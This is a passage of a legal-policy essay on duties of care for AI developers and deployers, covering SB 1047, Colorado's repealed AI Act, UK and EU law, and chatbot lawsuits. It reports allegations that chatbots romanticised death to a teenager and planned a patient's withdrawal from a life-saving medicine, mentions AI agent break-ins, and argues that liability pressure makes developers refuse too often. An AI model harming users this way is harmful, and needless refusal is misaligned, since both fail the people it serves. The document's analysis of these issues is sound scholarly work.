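How much care is reasonable? In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was careless to leave a barge unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. He compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

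*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safeguard costs $2 million and would eliminate a 1% chance of a $500 million loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million, which is more than the safeguard costs, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. But few safeguards remove a risk completely. If this one only cut the chance from 1% to 0.7%, it would reduce the expected loss by 0.003 × $500 million = $1.5 million, and the developer could reasonably do without it.

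With AI, the probability of harm is often unknown. If one expert puts it at 0.01% and another at 5%, the expected loss is anywhere from $50,000 to $25 million. A court can instead calculate the break-even probability, which is $2 million ÷ $500 million = 0.4%, and ask whether the evidence suggests the actual probability is higher or lower. That question is easier, but here one expert's estimate is below 0.4% and the other's is above it.

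Ignorance is not necessarily a defence, because finding out may itself be a reasonable precaution. Suppose the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%. The average is about 1%, so a developer that knows nothing more should pay $2 million for the safeguard (assuming it works perfectly). Now suppose that a $100,000 test would reveal the true figure. Half the time the developer would buy the safeguard, and half the time it would accept an expected loss of $50,000. Its average cost would be

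$100,000 + ½ × $2,000,000 + ½ × $50,000 = $1,125,000

The test saves $875,000 on average, so a developer that skipped it could not easily claim that it did not know the risk. Real tests for rare disasters are usually less conclusive.

Courts rarely do this calculation. They look instead at industry practice, technical standards and the company's own documents. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand found tug owners liable because their tugs lacked working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, even though most of the industry did not supply them. Similarly, a developer could not defend itself simply by showing that its rivals skip the same test.

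### California's SB 1047

California came close to putting a duty of care for AI developers into statute. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune, according to Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms*. It also set minimum amounts of computation. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent their models from posing an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm". The bill defined this as:

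- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a human did it
- "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity

The final category is an open-ended phrase like the one Congress chose in 1914. It required developers to consider disasters that no legislator had imagined, but only very large ones. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has an equivalent.

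The bill also listed what courts were to consider when judging "reasonable care": the quality of the developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the plans of similar developers. The attorney general could have held developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to KQED, so the state would not always have had to wait for an injury.

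The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and dozens of current and former employees of leading AI companies supported the bill. In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2024), they argued that it was "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told KQED that people were already trying to do the things it covered, such as shutting down the electric grid. Opponents, including the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi, feared that it would stifle innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up had raised $230 million, shared that fear, Fortune (2024) reported.

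Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous (GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*). He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but insisted that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science" (West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill*, 2024).

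Newsom's first objection is to the threshold, not to the duty, and the legislature could have met it by covering more models. The second is a real disagreement, because he wanted rules that depend on where people use AI. But he overstated how strict the bill was, since its duty of care covered only mass casualties and comparable disasters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept roughly those requirements and left out the duty of reasonable care.

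### Colorado repeals its duty before it applies

Colorado chose a much narrower duty. Its 2024 AI Act addressed only "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. According to Alston & Bird, developers and deployers of systems used in these decisions had to use reasonable care and document what they did. The duty covered "known or reasonably foreseeable risks", according to *A Bill for an Act*, a Colorado bill to abolish it.

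This duty of care applied to a list of uses and would have covered general-purpose models poorly. The Act made developers responsible only for discrimination arising from a system's "intended and contracted uses". It also exempted chatbots that answer questions under a policy against harmful content, unless they became a substantial factor in one of the listed decisions. A landlord who secretly asked a chatbot to rank his tenants would have had duties of his own, but the developer could have argued that it never contracted for that use.

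Governor Jared Polis asked for revisions when he signed the Act, according to LexBlog. The Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but legislators could not agree on changes in a special session in August 2025 and postponed it to 30 June 2026. In October 2025, Polis set up a working group that included technology companies, hospitals, school districts and consumer advocates.

xAI sued over Colorado's AI law on 9 April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that xAI cited its constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department argued that the required disclosures were compelled speech and that avoiding discrimination would force companies to consider race and sex, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The state's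 attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the court paused enforcement only because a replacement law was likely, and did not rule on these arguments.

Polis signed the repeal on 14 May 2026. A narrower law on automated decisions, without the duty of care, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

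Businesses disliked the Colorado AI Act's uncertainty and paperwork. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* calls the old standards vague, and Lieberman (2026), in *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act*, ranks the Act's requirements among the most burdensome in the country. Supporters thought companies should check a system for discrimination before using it, because rejected applicants seldom learn how the system reached its result. The Act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, blamed "massive amounts of money" for its failure, according to Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*.

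No company had to comply with the duty before it was repealed, so the repeal is not evidence of how well it would have worked. But it suggests that a state will find it hard to keep an open-ended duty in law until it takes effect, especially when companies have two years to imagine the worst ways a court might interpret it.

### Britain starts with a general duty

The UK government proposed a general duty of care for online companies in its *Online Harms White Paper* of April 2019. Lorna Woods and William Perrin, working with the Carnegie UK Trust, had developed the idea from health and safety law. Since 1974 British employers have had to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and no Act lists every factory hazard. The white paper named 23 online harms but left the list open, since a fixed one could delay action on new harms.

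Speech proved harder to regulate than machinery, partly because people disagree about whether an insulting post is a harm, while almost everyone agrees that a severed finger is. Critics also objected that companies facing fines would delete lawful material to be safe. The draft bill of May 2021 split the single duty into several, and in November 2022 the government dropped the duties covering content that was legal but harmful to adults. The Online Safety Act of October 2023 relies on more than 130 listed "priority offences", such as fraud and encouraging suicide, alongside a general category for other offences against individuals. An open-ended duty survives mainly for children. Services must also protect them from unlisted content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children.

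The Act covers only some chatbots. It applies to search engines, sites that publish pornography, and services on which users share content with one another. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that a chatbot could fall under the Act if it searched the web or let users share what it produced. A chatbot that does neither and only talks to one person is largely outside the Act. In early 2026 Ofcom investigated X over Grok's sexual images but said it could not investigate the creation of such images on the separate Grok service. Ministers' new power over illegal AI-generated content could close this gap.

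The original proposal had much the same gap, so the list of offences does not explain it. The duty proposed in 2019 covered companies that let people share content or interact with each other online, so it would also have excluded a chatbot that talks to one person. A duty of care can be written without a list of harms, but the law still has to define who owes it.

### The chatbot lawsuits

American courts have had to consider chatbots without waiting for a statute. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. Assuming Garcia's allegations were true, as judges must at that stage, she held that by releasing the product the companies had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that they were in a position to control, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI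 Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The companies agreed in principle to settle this and similar cases in January 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*), so no court decided whether they had been careless or had caused the death.

Unlike Character.AI, which offers companionship, ChatGPT is sold for almost any use. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. They allege that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). In Hand's terms, they claim that the burden of the safeguard was small. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times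 and that he had been suicidal for years before using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). By February 2026 the court had not ruled on duty, defect or causation (Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026)).

San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman is handling a coordinated group of suits, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Microsoft is also a defendant, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 suits by 1 December. In one of the newest, a father from Lebanon, interviewed in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib,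 who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. The complaint alleges that after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot took on the role of a philosophy mentor and later romanticised death.

A negligence claim doesn't depend on a legislator having banned chatbots from discussing Stoic philosophy, which no legislator would think to do or should do. If the court follows the usual approach, it will ask whether OpenAI could foresee that a vulnerable teenager might come to harm in long personal conversations, and OpenAI's own figures on suicidal users make it hard to deny that it could. The family would still have to prove breach and causation. Courts have traditionally been slow to hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide, though there are exceptions.

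Developers' own rules can count against them, because a company that bans a use has evidently foreseen it. The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had planned her withdrawal from the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). OpenAI's usage policy bans such advice without a professional's involvement.

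Cases about attacks on other people depend more on what the developer knew. In a suit reported by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a woman alleges that OpenAI did nothing after she told it that a named user was generating false clinical reports about her and sending them to her family and colleagues. OpenAI is also defending a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the woman's allegations are true, her case is much the easier one, because she had identified both the user and the victim.

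State governments have mostly avoided having to prove negligence. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June and shortly before Texas did. Their main allegation is that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints also cite the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa added a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

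None of the chatbot cases appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. The closest precedent is probably from social media. In March a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman suggests that early wins may give claimants false hope, or else that such lawsuits may "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

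### Liability without carelessness

Many of these claimants also rely on product liability, under which even a careful manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product. OpenAI argues that this stricter law does not apply to ChatGPT because it is a service. The outcome of Judge Schulman's cases may depend on that question.

The EU has settled this question by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries the agent causes, even if the company was not at fault, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. The developer of the underlying model can also be liable if a defect in the model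 made the product defective.

Foreseeability still matters under the directive. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use", not only the use its maker intended. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but not by showing that it failed to look.

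The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Courts can order a company to disclose documents, and can presume a defect or a causal link if a case is so technical that proving either would be excessively difficult. This is important for a family that has a chat history but does not know how the developer trained the model.

But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. A customer whose AI agent wastes his savings gets nothing under it. ActuIA cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear their agents' losses. A rejected job applicant also gets nothing, as would a company like Hugging Face if an AI agent destroyed its business data. Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt.

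The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. The break-ins by AI agents have revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed MEP Brando Benifei, who wants new legislation to fill the gaps. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the centrist parties in the European Parliament are divided. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said a Green MEP, dismissing the claim that liability deters innovation.

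### Vagueness, hindsight and over-caution

The most common complaint about a duty of care is that it is vague, and the usual remedy is a code of practice. Under the Online Safety Act, for instance, a company that follows Ofcom's codes is treated as having met its duty, but it may choose other measures if they are equally effective. Regulators can update a code much faster than legislators can amend a statute.

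Codes can be vague too. The EU's Code of Practice tells developers of the most capable models to allocate responsibility for systemic risk within the company. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission report, is devoted to interpreting that one commitment. It separates four roles (overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance) and turns them into a detailed checklist, drawing on other safety-critical industries. A developer who wants certainty therefore has to read the Act, the code and then the checklist. I think this is normal for a young field, but it still leaves developers working from a list, though the list covers precautions rather than uses.

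Hindsight is a more serious problem, because an accident looks more likely once it has happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three quarters of those asked to decide in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Other participants were told that the flood had happened, and most of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

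A developer can protect itself to some extent by keeping dated records of what it tested and why it accepted the remaining risk. Legislators can go further with a safe harbour, which protects companies that take specified steps. Colorado's repealed Act would have created a presumption that a company used reasonable care if it met the Act's other requirements. It would also have given a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following a recognised risk-management framework. A presumption like Colorado's is safer than full immunity because a claimant can still show that the company met every requirement but ignored an obvious danger. Ball has proposed a stronger shield that would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse if they opt into private certification. That would remove the duty for many of the uses developers did not name, so much would depend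 on how strict the certifiers were.

Over-caution is the hardest of these objections to answer. Hand's formula can account for it in principle, because the burden of a safeguard includes the benefits it destroys. If a $2 million filter also blocks lawful answers worth $4 million to users, its total cost is $6 million, which is more than the $5 million it saves. But a patient who takes bad advice from a chatbot can sue, while a patient it refuses to help almost never can, so a developer that thinks only about lawsuits will refuse too often. Codes and safe harbours reduce this pressure only if they also treat needless refusals as failures.

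Mandatory insurance can help when a developer takes too little care because it could never pay for the damage. If a start-up has only $100 million, a 1% chance of a $500 million disaster costs it at most $1 million on average, so it has no financial reason to buy a $2 million safeguard. If the law required it to insure the full amount, a fair premium would be about $5 million without the safeguard and far less with it.

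But insurers also need to know how likely harm is, and they have little more evidence than the courts do. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers had a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, so in 1957 Congress required reactor operators to carry insurance, capped their liability and promised public money above what insurers would cover. That worked for an industry with a few dozen licensed sites, but it would be much harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can copy and run without a licence.

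## Can rules at the point of use do the job?

A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes has doctors who can check the summaries, and it answers to a health regulator. The model's developer may not know the hospital exists. Supporters of deployment-context obligations would therefore place most of the rules on the hospital. Nobody would have to list every use of the model in advance, because an organisation that finds a new use for it already has to obey the law of its field.

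### Why the setting matters

The UK government white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) compares a chatbot that sorts customers' queries for an online clothes shop with a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. The shop's chatbot may delay a refund if it makes a mistake, but a mistake by the medical one may kill someone. The white paper concludes that the two should not face the same rules, even if they run on similar technology.

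Testing the model alone would not tell them apart. A developer cannot know before release whether a tired nurse will check the chatbot's suggestion or accept it. Wang and colleagues use the term "framing trap" for judging a technology without considering the people and institutions around it, and they make the same criticism of the assessments that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required.

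Much of the law that applies at the point of use also exists already. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot on its website had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline was responsible for the information on its website, so the passenger did not need a law on chatbots. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned lawyers, who already had a duty not to mislead the court, that they could face contempt proceedings for citing cases that an AI had invented.

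A regulator that knows its field can also use tests that do not depend on the technology. In 1978 American agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring, which treats a selection rate for one group below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence that the procedure may discriminate. An employer that shortlists 50% of the men and 35% of the women has a ratio of 70%, so its procedure fails the test, whether the ranking came from a general chatbot, a specialised CV scorer or a manager.

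Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators generally target what AI does and its consequences. A rule for the model itself has to leave out the details that make each use risky, so they expect it to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

Rules at the point of use avoid much of the guesswork in listing AI uses. A law against discriminatory hiring, for example, prohibits an outcome, so it covers tools that nobody has invented yet. But this approach works only in fields that are already regulated. Hiring, medicine and aviation have had rules for decades, while nobody was regulating companionship when people began confiding in chatbots.

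### Following a risk from idea to harm

Wang and colleagues also want regulators to look beyond the AI supply chain to what they call the "risk chain", the series of steps by which somebody's intention becomes harm. To use a biological weapon, for example, an attacker needs an idea and then biological data, such as a pathogen's genome. The attacker then has to turn the data into a live organism, grow it, test it and release it. A general-purpose model may help with the first steps, but the later ones require materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

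Regulators would first identify what makes each step difficult, then which existing rules rely on that difficulty, and finally whether AI removes it. A model might combine several steps into one, find a way to use materials that nobody controls, or make the work faster and cheaper. Rules that control dangerous materials may still work well, but a model that can reconstruct details removed from published papers, for instance, undermines rules that rely on keeping methods secret.

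This leads to measures that do not mention AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, licensing researchers who handle dangerous pathogens and securing their laboratories. A company that checks DNA orders can stop a suspicious one whichever model the customer used. That is a large advantage over rules for developers, which people can escape by switching to a model from another country.

The method depends on the chain passing through something that regulators can control. The chain leading to a biological weapon does, at least for now. But a fake nude picture needs only a photograph and a computer, and a cyberattack can happen entirely on networks, so there may be no laboratory or materials supplier to inspect. Wang and colleagues accept that intimate images may be an exception to their general advice. Because the harm is immediate, cheap to cause and hard to undo, they suggest that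 a law could require image generators to have filters, which would be a rule for the generator's supplier.

### What deployers have to do

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. A deployer must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a system on the high-risk list makes or helps to make decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and stop using the system.

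Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before they first use a system. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A city council that wants a system to help decide who receives housing support, for example, must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the decisions may affect, how those groups could be harmed, who will oversee the system, and what the council will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It must then report the results to the national authority. A private haulage firm that uses AI to rank job applicants does not have to carry out this assessment, although Article 26 applies to it.

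None of these duties has been tested in practice, because the AI Omnibus postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Rules at the point of use can also depend on a list. These duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so if a company uses a general assistant for something that Annex III leaves out, Article 26 does not apply, however serious the consequences.

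Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaces the state's repealed AI Act on 1 January 2027, focuses on the person affected by a decision. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and lending. A company must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the tool's role, let the person correct inaccurate personal data, and provide human review where commercially reasonable.

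These rights would help a tenant whom a screening tool had confused with a debtor of the same name. She would learn that a tool was involved, correct the record and ask a person to look again. The rights would do less for a woman whom a tool had marked down slightly because of her sex. Her personal data would be accurate, and a reviewer looking at her file alone might see nothing wrong.

### Ball's objections

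Ball sees a role for use-based regulation. He thinks enforcing existing law after the fact should remain the main way to deal with crimes people commit with AI. But he argues that regulating uses can easily become onerous and is not enough even when legislators design it well. Some of his claims are stronger than others.

He first observes that many laws described as regulating uses act before anyone has done harm. They add procedures to companies' existing duties, and he cites Colorado's 2024 Act and the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment. He is right, though the EU's assessment applies to a fairly small group of deployers.

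The value of the extra procedures depends on his next claim, that existing liability already gives companies a reason to take care, particularly in heavily regulated fields. That is convincing in the Air Canada case, where the passenger knew what the chatbot had told him and could prove it, but less so in hiring, where a rejected applicant rarely knows that a tool ranked her, let alone why. A company has little to fear from people who don't know they could sue, so a duty to notify applicants makes existing liability more effective.

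Ball also complains that paperwork does not define responsible deployment. He would prefer that regulators write quantitative, objective standards for their industries. His criticism applies to the impact assessment, because Article 27 requires the council to describe the risks to applicants for housing support but does not specify how much risk is too much. The four-fifths rule is closer to what Ball wants, though it is hard to imagine an equally simple number for a good conversation about grief. Such standards would still apply at the point of use, so on this point Ball is arguing for better use-based rules rather than fewer.

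His most important objection concerns scale. He imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law deals only with uses, the police have to respond to each fraud, while the developer of the model may have no duty to prevent the next day's. If each case took one officer two working days (an invented figure), the police would need 20,000 officers to keep up. A developer whose servers handled all the requests might notice the pattern and block it once.

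Ball adds that it would be unjust to leave the whole cost with the police, and therefore with taxpayers, when the developer earns money from the service. This does not settle how developers should pay. Ball opposes relying on lawsuits and prefers voluntary private certification, but the argument from scale holds whether or not one accepts his alternative, as long as the model runs on the developer's own machines.

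### Britain tries the context-based approach

The UK has relied on this approach more consistently than the EU. The AI Standards Hub's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* summarises the white paper of March 2023, which set five principles for existing regulators to interpret within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest decisions. For example, the data protection regulator would apply them to personal data, and the medicines regulator to medical devices. The government did not create an AI regulator or put the principles into law.

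In February 2024, the UK government published its response to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The response still held that, for the large majority of AI systems, it was more effective to focus on how people use AI in a specific context, but it made an exception for "highly capable general-purpose" systems.

One flaw in a widely used model can cause harm in many sectors. If the same biased model supports decisions in both healthcare and recruitment, the regulator for each sector may see only part of the problem. No single regulator's remit fits such a model well, and many regulators would struggle to enforce their rules against the companies that design and train it. They can reach the organisations that deploy the model, but those organisations may not be able to identify or reduce the risks.

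The response illustrates this with an invented accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a recruitment tool from a British software company. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith, who brings a discrimination claim. The tool relies on a foreign company's model, which was trained on biased employment data. Under equality law it can be difficult to hold anyone except the end deployer liable, so the accountants may have to pay for a fault they did not cause and could not see. The government worried that this would put companies off using AI, and that the companies best able to fix the problem would have no reason to.

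The government concluded that all countries would eventually want binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. It suggested identifying those models by a combination of training computation and capability tests, with thresholds that could change quickly. But it would not "rush to regulate", and for now it relied on voluntary commitments and the new AI Safety Institute. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed the analysis but called for legislation soon. It warned that if regulators could not reach the right companies, smaller ones might carry too much of the burden.

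Existing regulators did not get much money for the work either. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a parliamentary committee pointed out in 2024 that the government had provided £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills. Split equally among the 14 regulators the government had asked for plans, that was about £714,000 each.

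After Labour won the July 2024 election, the King's Speech that month promised to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to do so. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one speaker was still urging ministers to put the white paper's principles into statute (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Parliament did ban particular uses of AI in the meantime, such as generating fake intimate images. The British government, though committed to rules at the point of use, concluded within a year that they left a gap, and then did not fill it. This does not show that such rules fail where they apply.

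### Two committees and a prime minister

Two parliamentary committees examined that gap in the autumn of 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September, after ten hearings that year. The report focused mainly on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. The committee found the existing law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. It also objected that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have less power and fewer resources and are not in the best position to prevent harm.

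The committee called for a new regulator and an AI bill that would ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to risk. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, the committee's 20 recommendations included banning the inference of people's emotions and requiring due diligence from developers as well as deployers. The committee therefore kept the idea that risk depends on use but rejected the conclusion that the deployer alone should answer for it. The government replied on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

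The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, focused on the most capable models. It identified ten gaps in British law, including that the government has no statutory power to examine a model, that nobody has to report incidents, and that no authority can halt a model's release. The AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) relies on developers' cooperation to test models.

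The committee thought that five approaches might be needed together:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with protections and remedies for individuals
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

The committee said that none of these measures would be sufficient alone. Its list includes both rules for users and duties for developers, so it did not see them as rivals. Targeted laws can deal precisely with harms that legislators know about, but not with those they have missed. A duty on developers can cover the missed harms, but a British court may struggle to enforce it against a company in the United States or China, where most leading developers are. Criminal penalties work only against people the police can find. The committee asked the government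 for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" he wants countries to agree on: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check their work, and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact". He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

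The tone changed partly because of a letter from the AI Security Institute, which Burnham read out. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute warned that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it stressed its uncertainty. Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

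Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Business Quarter reports that the government has no timetable for a bill and that the G20 summit where he hopes for agreement is in November 2027, although he accepted that some safeguards might have to start earlier. Most of his guardrails concern what developers do, whereas the general laws that apply to AI in Britain, such as those on equality, data protection and consumer rights, mainly affect the organisations that use it. Until ministers legislate or reach an agreement, they are relying on developers to follow the guardrails voluntarily. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, questioned how far developers would do so, telling Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe.

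### When there is no deployer

Suppose a nurse and a father each ask the same chatbot how much of a medicine a child can take. The nurse's hospital has pharmacists, procedures and a regulator, while the father has only the chatbot. He is not a deployer under the AI Act, and it would make little sense to require him to keep logs or arrange human oversight.

His situation is typical, since OpenAI's usage study found that most messages had nothing to do with work. Duties that fall only on organisations using AI professionally would leave out most of these conversations, including nearly all those in which people might come to depend emotionally on a chatbot.

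A defender of context-based rules could reply that the company offering the chatbot to the public is operating at the point of use. New York and California take this view when they require operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users. But the company that operates ChatGPT also develops the model, so regulating the operator means regulating the developer. Such a rule also has to cover everything people do with the product. A regulator who wanted different rules for medical advice, homework and companionship would have to define each use, and one conversation can include all three.

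### When the deployer cannot see the problem

An employer can find out some things about a hiring tool by using it, but a small employer may be unable to detect even severe bias. Suppose a tool shortlists 50% of men and 35% of women who are equally qualified, which fails the four-fifths rule. If 20 men and 20 women apply, one would expect the tool to choose ten men and seven women. A gap of three people could easily be chance. The standard error of the difference between the two rates, a measure of how much it varies by luck, is

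√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 20) ≈ 0.15

or 15 percentage points, the same size as the gap itself. If the tool's supplier combined the results of 100 such employers, it would have 2,000 men and 2,000 women. The standard error would fall to about 1.5 points, and the bias would be unmistakable.

The employer knows more about the job, but only the supplier has enough cases to see the pattern. A law that makes the employer alone responsible therefore relies on a party that cannot discover the breach by itself. The employer could compare results with other employers or pay for an audit, but both are expensive for a firm that hires twice a year.

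Even a good audit may soon be out of date. Developers update their models so often that the model ranking applicants in June may differ from the one the auditor tested in May. Deployers can ask for a contract term that requires notice of model changes. Large ones such as banks may get it, but a small firm usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. This is why the human rights committee wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, and why the EU's Article 25 obliges some suppliers to share information.

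### Open-weight models

Open weights make some of these problems easier. A hospital that downloads a model can keep using the version it tested for years, retest it as often as it likes and run it without sending patients' notes to anyone. But it still cannot work out from billions of parameters why the model omitted an allergy.

Rules at the point of use also apply to such a hospital as easily as to any other. In the EU, an open-source licence does not exempt a high-risk system from the Act. British equality law still applies to a British employer that uses a Chinese open-weight model to reject women. This is a substantial point in favour of regulating deployers, because the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects cheap open-weight models, increasingly from China, to spread widely through the economy.

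Rules at the point of use are harder to enforce against people who want to do harm. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and runs it at home to write malware has no supervisor, and the developer usually can't see what the model is doing. The authorities can prosecute the user only if they find them. For biological weapons, a DNA supplier may notice a suspicious order. If a harm doesn't depend on a step where someone else could notice and intervene, the last good opportunity to prevent it may be before the developer publishes the model.

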